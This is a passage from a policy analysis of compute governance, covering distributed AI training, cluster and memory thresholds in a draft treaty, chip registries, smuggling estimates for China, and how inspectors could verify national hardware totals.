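Epoch AI imagined a model with 72 trillion weights that the sites would train for about 100 days. Each step would process 1.1 billion tokens and take nearly five seconds. To lengthen the run by no more than 5 per cent, or about five days, the sites would have to exchange corrections within a quarter of a second at each step. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring through fibre, which leaves enough time to send the corrections if each link carries 6 million Gbit/s. This is 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic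 cable, but Epoch AI put the cost of the network at $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither company has said how far apart the data centres were. NVIDIA has tested training a model with 340 billion weights between two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus when it can supply enough power, because long links can fail, complicate the engineering and require permits from many authorities. It expects companies to spread training over several sites once they need more than about 10 gigawatts.

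A design like this would defeat a limit that applies to each building or each power connection, but a registration rule would still cover every site. The smallest of the 23 sites would hold about 275,000 H100-equivalents, well above every cluster threshold proposed by governments and researchers. The reporting rule the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would probably have treated all 23 as one cluster, because it counted machines joined by links faster than 300 Gbit/s. Fibre between large sites is therefore mainly a problem of definition, which drafters can solve by counting connected sites together. Small sites that exchange little data are harder to deal with, because inspectors may not know that they exist or are connected.

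### What spreading out changes for governance

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two situations that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation trains a model across several distant sites. In decentralised training, members of a community contribute the chips and no central body coordinates them. A regulator can hold the organisation responsible in the first case, but may find nobody to hold responsible in the second.

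One concern Kryś and colleagues raise is "compute structuring", named by analogy with splitting a bank deposit to avoid a reporting rule. A developer could divide a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees enough computation to report. The companies might notice patterns in how much data a customer sends and where it goes, but they would have to share information with one another, and developers can disguise such patterns. Kryś and colleagues thought that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with this.

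They also worry that a model could be hard to shut down. A government can switch off a data centre, but a network with no central controller can reorganise itself when some machines disappear. No training network was that independent when they wrote, although some developers were aiming for it. Decoupled DiLoCo has a central program that a government could target, but it too can continue after losing a whole group of chips. Closing one site may therefore slow a forbidden run without stopping it.

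Mueller argues that AI hardware is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over all distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic. The review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature and warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

Mueller's argument works well against a rule that depends on seeing large clusters. It is less convincing against controls on chips, because spreading out a training run does not reduce the number of chips it needs. Kryś and colleagues make this point in defence of export controls, and add that large companies can adopt any improvement the volunteers discover. Consumer hardware is also a weaker substitute than its total speed suggests. Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics processors, but Kryś and colleagues caution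 against converting its speed directly into AI training, because training is a very different kind of work. They also see benefits in decentralised training, including less concentrated power over AI and access to private data that its owners would not hand to a company.

### A second criterion for memory

In a 2026 simulation for MIRI, Rahman found that clusters each below the draft treaty's registration limit could together exceed the training thresholds in both the treaty and existing laws.

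Rahman fitted the simulation's main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then extended them by up to 300 times in model size and 250 times in the number of copies. He considers the general finding robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10²⁶ operations. The finding is easiest to believe for the treaty's own thresholds, since INTELLECT-1 passed the lower one and Covenant-72B came close to the higher one. Claims about secret runs at the frontier depend much more on the simulation.

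The draft treaty includes a memory test because of this finding. A cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory now needs registration even if its chips are slow, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026).

Memory matters because each site in low-communication training normally holds a complete copy of the model. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, gives the usual requirement as 16 bytes for every weight. Two bytes store the weight, two store its gradient, four store a more precise copy of the weight and eight store the running averages that guide its corrections. The largest model that fits within the new limit is therefore about

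1,280 gigabytes ÷ 16 bytes = 80 billion weights,

before leaving any room for the data that the chips are processing. Methods that use fewer bytes per weight can fit a somewhat larger model.

A common rule of thumb is that training makes the best use of computation at about 20 tokens per weight. A model with 80 billion weights would therefore train on 1.6 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10²³ operations, just under the treaty's ban. A developer could train the same model for longer, but each further operation would improve it less than if the model were larger. At 10²⁵ operations, it would have trained on 13 times as many tokens as the rule of thumb suggests. This inefficiency is mild at first and grows as training continues, and developers often accept some of it because small models are cheaper to run.

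The alternative is to split one copy of the model across several sites. As with Lucid Computing's pods, that brings back much of the traffic that DiLoCo removed, unless the sites compress the data so heavily that training suffers.

Mixture-of-experts models are especially hard to train within the limit. They use only part of the network for each token, which reduces arithmetic but not memory, because the chips must still store all the weights. The model that Wojdyla describes has 535 billion weights and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. Training it takes roughly 8,600 gigabytes of memory, nearly seven times the new limit.

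Rahman estimates that the memory test would force an evader to operate about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10²⁵-operation model by roughly 50 per cent. MIRI's earlier blog post also said five times as many sites, but that the cost would nearly double. Both estimates come from Rahman's modelling, so they share its uncertainty. Rahman accepts that the test does not make evasion impossible. The extra sites are likely to matter more than the extra cost, since a government that wanted a forbidden model would probably pay 50 per cent more for it.

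The wording of the test could still cause trouble, because MIRI's explanation refers to high-bandwidth memory while the definition refers to accelerator memory, which is broader. Neither term covers the ordinary memory and storage in a server, which Lucid's design also caps.

### More sites to keep secret

Defenders of the cluster limit reply that a training run spread across many small sites is hard to keep secret even if each site is easy to hide. Somebody has to buy the chips, rent the buildings, install the machines and repair them. MIRI thinks a secret frontier run would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that any of those people might report it.

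Rahman would encourage whistleblowers with rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result. Investigators could also look for unexplained purchases, as they do when searching for money laundering. These methods should work well against a private company in an open economy, but they are much weaker against a government, which can order the chips through its own agencies and threaten the people who install them. Rahman therefore rates whistleblowing as highly effective against private groups but of low effectiveness against states.

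Finding a site also would not prove a violation, because every site in such a network could be lawful on its own. MIRI acknowledges that the operator could deny doing anything forbidden. Inspectors would need records or equipment that connected the site to the others. The United States and Russia allowed each other up to 18 inspections a year of their nuclear forces under their last arms treaty. Rahman suggests short-notice inspections of suspected AI sites, and recommends inspecting several at once because a run can survive the loss of some of its sites.

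A chip registry avoids part of this difficulty because it records who owns each chip and when the chip changes hands, regardless of the size of the cluster. Spreading a training run over several sites makes evading the registry harder, since the developer needs more chips to make up for the lost efficiency. Inspectors could also check the registry by having new chips answer timed signals from known servers. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server.

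Rahman rates a registry with such location checks as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states, the best rating he gives any measure he recommends. But most chips already in use cannot perform the checks, and owners cannot add the feature without suitable firmware. Chips sold before a registry began could stay outside it for as long as they work, and methods like Decoupled DiLoCo would let an evader combine them with newer chips in the same training run.

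## Whether a country's total can be counted

To check a national total, inspectors must also estimate how many chips are missing from the registry. They can look for the buildings that house AI chips, or they can follow the chips from the factories that make them.

### Finding sites and following chips

Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking the chips. They expect that developers will be able to spread a training run over sites of about 5,000 chips each, and they think a government could hide sites of that size. Five thousand H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, which is too little to stand out in a national electricity supply.

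Searching for data centres also means searching many buildings that have nothing to do with AI. When Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' electricity use. Some of the other data centres run classified government networks, and their owners would resist foreign inspectors. Inspectors who got in would still have to look for AI chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to start with the chips, which come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants.

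Inspectors would record new chips at those plants and then check that the chips stay where their owners say they are. They could visit sites, count the chips and install cameras. This needs no new technology, but the inspectors would need permission to enter.

The main reason to watch sites as well as factories is that so many chips already exist. Sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and inspectors can no longer track those from the factory. A government can also photograph a rival's data centres without permission, but it can read factory records only if the rival provides them. Scher and Thiergart recommend using both methods. They think site monitoring may be enough for a government that regulates its own companies, but not for checking on another government.

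As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, success with one method makes the other easier. If inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement begins, because no more chips can reach those sites. If some new chips escape tracking, inspectors have to keep searching.

### What satellites and electricity records can find

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size usually has a large cooling plant that looks out of place on a fairly small building. Sites a tenth as large use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals or hotels, so satellite images reveal far fewer of these sites.

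The 10-megawatt figure rests on one open study, Joshua Clymer's 2025 test of a data-centre classifier. The classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four used 3.2 megawatts, so the method's real limit could lie anywhere between 3.2 and 10. Intelligence agencies may also do better than open researchers. But newer chips fit more computing power under the same limit. Ten megawatts can run enough Nvidia GB200 racks to match the speed of about 12,500 H100s.

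Electricity records are also better for finding large AI sites than small ones. AI sites draw a lot of power steadily, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, probably an undercount because it misses some Chinese sites. Inspectors could check every site on a list of that length, even after adding cryptocurrency mines and factories that run around the clock. If the threshold were 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 H100s, the list would have to include ordinary businesses, which number in the millions. Inspectors would also need electricity companies to cooperate.

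These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They call the range very uncertain because there is so little research on concealment. A site with 100,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours.

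### The public count

Koopmanschap and Barten take their totals from Epoch AI, which estimates how many AI chips companies have sold and who owns them.

| Part of the count, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All chips counted | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to named companies | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 million | 5.5% |
| Other owners, known and unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |
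| Located in identified sites, whoever owns them | About 3 million | 15% |

Koopmanschap and Barten describe these as numbers of chips, but they appear to be H100-equivalents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives about 20 million H100-equivalents for all sales from 2022 to 2025.

Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images. Inspectors with legal powers could find many more sites, which would raise the share found above 15 per cent.

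Most chip companies do not publish exact sales, so Epoch AI estimates the number of each type of chip from their revenue. It then divides the chips among owners using company statements, analysts' estimates and investment figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists several limits to the result. The count records who owns a chip, not where the chip is or who rents it. It leaves out unsold stock, and chips may not be running until weeks or months after the seller records the sale. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips.

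This method works better for the United States than for China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Inspectors would have covered most of the world's total by counting the hardware of those five American companies.

The figures for 2025 are well out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total has grown at the same rate, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than China's total in the table.

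Other methods give China a larger share than Phillips-Robins and Tan's estimate, which put the ratio of US to Chinese computing power between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. Epoch AI's newer estimate, based on customs records and domestic production, puts 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, or 7 to 1. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which counted known sites, found 75 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in China, or 5 to 1. That last ratio depends heavily on which sites the researchers could find. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats site-based figures for China as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

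### Chinese production and smuggled chips

Estimates of China's own production differ, but not by enough to make a count unreliable. For 2026, the Institute for Progress's comparison of exports with Chinese output implies about 250,000 H100-equivalents, while CNAS estimates 390,000. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

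By early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, measured by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. American sales records will therefore cover less of China's total than they used to, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to count it.

Smuggling is a much larger source of uncertainty.

| Estimate of smuggling into China | Period | Middle estimate | Range |
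|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2025) | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Aqib Zakaria, ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. One was to add up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described, about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total, and adjust for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Two unproven cases make up about nine-tenths of that total. Most of the uncertainty comes from Epoch AI's assumption that investigators had detected between 10 and 80 per cent of all smuggling.

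The other method was to multiply the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, which gave a middle estimate of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the first. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both ranges are very wide and some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. The three estimates in the table are not fully independent either, because Zakaria and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS model.

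A newer paper, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be about 1.1 million chips if all were H100s, each using 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the site's other equipment. This total is within Epoch AI's range but well above its middle estimate, and it may include chips that arrived in 2026.

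Public records can narrow these ranges. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, combined trade data with company and Chinese government records to identify three likely routes, one of them through university purchases.

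Comparing the number of chips shipped with the number found at sites can also reveal missing chips. Epoch AI cites reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found servers and racks holding about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of roughly 50,000 does not prove that any chips went to China, but a treaty inspector would want an explanation.

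Even chips with a known location can be hard to assign to a country. In *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, Crawford (2026) separates chips in China from those just outside the mainland, such as the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Counting the reported 600,000 H200s would raise the 2025 figure for China by more than half. A treaty would have to specify whether a chip counts when a company buys it, when it crosses a border or when somebody installs it.

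Governments may know more than the public does. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the United States secretly has a credible estimate. But a secret estimate would be of limited use in a treaty dispute, because the government might be unwilling to show how it got the number.

### How large a hidden stock would matter

Suppose a treaty had limited China to 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Adding Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips to the 1.12 million in its count gives a total between 1.41 and 2.72 million. China could therefore have been anywhere from 590,000 under the limit to 720,000 over it. That range is two-thirds as large as the limit, even before allowing for errors in the 1.12 million.

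A ratio is just as sensitive. If the United States had 72 per cent of the 20.2 million, it had about 14.5 million H100-equivalents.

| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Chinese total | American total ÷ Chinese total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 million | 13.0 |
| 290,000 | 1.41 million | 10.3 |
| 660,000 | 1.78 million | 8.2 |
| 1.6 million | 2.72 million | 5.3 |

China would have been within Moolenaar's 10-to-1 limit only if smuggling was at the low end of the estimated range. If smuggling matched the middle estimate, an 8-to-1 limit would have left room for only about 40,000 more H100-equivalents.

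The earlier formula for permitted exports, U × (1/R − 1/r), also gives the hidden stock that would turn a certified ratio of r to 1 into a true ratio of R to 1. If the American total U is 14.5 million H100-equivalents, a hidden stock of about 360,000 would turn a certified 10 to 1 into a true 8 to 1, and 1.45 million would turn it into a true 5 to 1.

A lower ceiling makes each hidden chip more important. The next table gives hidden hardware as a percentage of what the treaty allows. The largest amount, one million, is Koopmanschap and Barten's rough upper bound for a hidden cluster, based on the number of chips with no traceable owner.

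| National ceiling, in H100-equivalents | 10,000 hidden | 100,000 hidden | 1 million hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 million | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |

Whether a 1 per cent error is acceptable depends on the purpose of the limit. With a ceiling of 10 million chips, a hidden 100,000 would hardly affect the balance between two countries. But those 100,000 chips could still carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a month, so the error would be too large for a treaty meant to prevent any such run.

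Hidden hardware also matters less if everyone else's total keeps growing. A million H100-equivalents was 5 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025 and would be 2 per cent if that total reached 50 million. An agreement that froze totals would stop this decline, so a country that hid chips at the start would keep its advantage for as long as the chips worked.

### Counting memory and links

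To check a joint ceiling, inspectors would need a count for each type of chip, not just a total in H100-equivalents, because they would have to add up each capped property separately.

A total based only on computing speed can greatly understate how much memory a country's chips have. Epoch AI estimates that China bought about $18 billion worth of H20s before the 2025 ban, with the combined speed of 220,000 H100s. At the specifications given earlier, that is about 1.5 million chips with as much memory as nearly 1.8 million H100s, so counting them as 220,000 H100s would leave out seven-eighths of their memory.

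This problem is growing. Epoch AI's index of inference performance accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as speed. By that index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6.

Factories and packaging plants could supply much of the missing information, but not all of it.

| Property | What inspectors could learn from production records | What they would have to learn elsewhere |
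|---|---|---|
| Speed | The design of each chip and the number made | Which chips still work |
| High-bandwidth memory | The number of memory stacks made, and how many go into each chip's package | Stocks from before monitoring began |
| Other memory | Little, because the same memory also goes into ordinary computers | What each server contains |
| Interconnect | The fastest links that each type of chip supports | The switches and cables that the owner has installed |
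| Power | The maximum rating of each type of chip | How much the whole site draws |

High-bandwidth memory is the easiest addition, because a few companies make it and factories attach it to the chip before sale. Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's memory, advanced logic and packaging capacity goes into chips for NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon. Its estimates do not cover Huawei, so counting China's memory would require records from Chinese packaging plants or an estimate of Huawei's stockpile.

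Interconnect is the hardest quantity to measure. Two countries with identical chips could have very different networks, and an owner can change the cables after an inspector has left. A national ceiling on links would probably have to count each chip's maximum link speed, whether or not the owner uses it.

### Layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could each provide evidence if the others failed. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

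Inspectors can attach taps and sensors only to machines they know about, so these devices alone cannot find undeclared hardware. Baker and colleagues therefore add ways to control chips wherever they are. Manufacturers could build chips or servers that refuse to run forbidden work, or inspectors could check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and searches for undeclared sites as supplements, because a determined government could get around them.

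Random sampling makes it practical to check a very large registry. If a share p of the registered chips is missing and inspectors ask to see n chips chosen at random,

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 10,000 of the one million chips in a registry (1 per cent) are missing, checking a sample of 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding that some are missing. If only 1,000 are missing, inspectors must check about 3,000 for the same chance. Sampling can't detect chips that were never registered, so older and smuggled chips remain the weak point.

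Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a violator will attack that part. Excellent monitoring of declared data centres would therefore do little to verify a national total if inspectors had no good way to find undeclared ones.

Whistleblowing and interviews could begin soonest. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credited 287 people, and any project that size has many people who might talk. But AI systems now do much of the work of developing AI, so a secret project may need fewer staff. Security features inside chips would take much longer. Baker and colleagues doubt that the features in current chips could withstand a government's attacks, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

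Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) give a similar timeline in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that governments cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort. Devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. New features inside the chip would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's hardware. Their plan also needs a neutral data centre, secured by both sides, where inspectors can test secret data without seeing it.

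That timetable is for rules about how chips are used, which are harder to check than a total. A national ceiling does not require inspectors to read anyone's code or data, so governments could start recording new chips while engineers were still developing the monitoring devices. However, they could not certify a total that soon. Harack and colleagues rely on satellite images and intelligence to discourage governments from omitting sites from their declarations, but neither can guarantee a complete count.

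### Whether a cluster limit is easier to check

A cluster limit also requires inspectors to find undeclared hardware. The draft treaty allows sixteen H100s to go unmonitored. These use about 22 kilowatts, and an undeclared cluster could be 600 times larger and still be too small for satellites to detect reliably. In practice, a cluster limit depends on tracking chips, just as a national ceiling does.

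In some ways a national ceiling is easier to check than a cluster limit, because small errors matter less. If inspectors missed 100 undeclared clusters of 17 H100s each, they would miss 100 violations of the cluster limit but only 0.17 per cent of a national ceiling of one million H100s. To check the national ceiling, they also would not need to know how owners had connected their chips, which factory records cannot show.

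A national limit is in some ways harder to verify than a cluster limit. Inspectors checking a cluster limit can ignore a laboratory with eight H100s, but many such laboratories could together hold a large share of a country's total. Inspectors could estimate these small holdings from sales records without visiting each owner, if the sales were legal and the records accurate. The parties would also have to agree on which country's total includes rented chips, a question that mostly doesn't arise under a cluster limit.

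The size of the ceiling matters more than the level at which it applies. With a ceiling of one million and a tolerance of 10 per cent, inspectors would need to rule out a hidden stock of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten think one site of that size would be difficult to hide, but ten sites of 10,000 would be easier, and inspectors would need good chip records to be confident. With a ceiling of 100,000, the same tolerance would be 10,000, and inspectors might miss a single site of that size.

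Both limits become harder to check each year that chips go unrecorded. If sales have kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, about 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 will have been sold that year.
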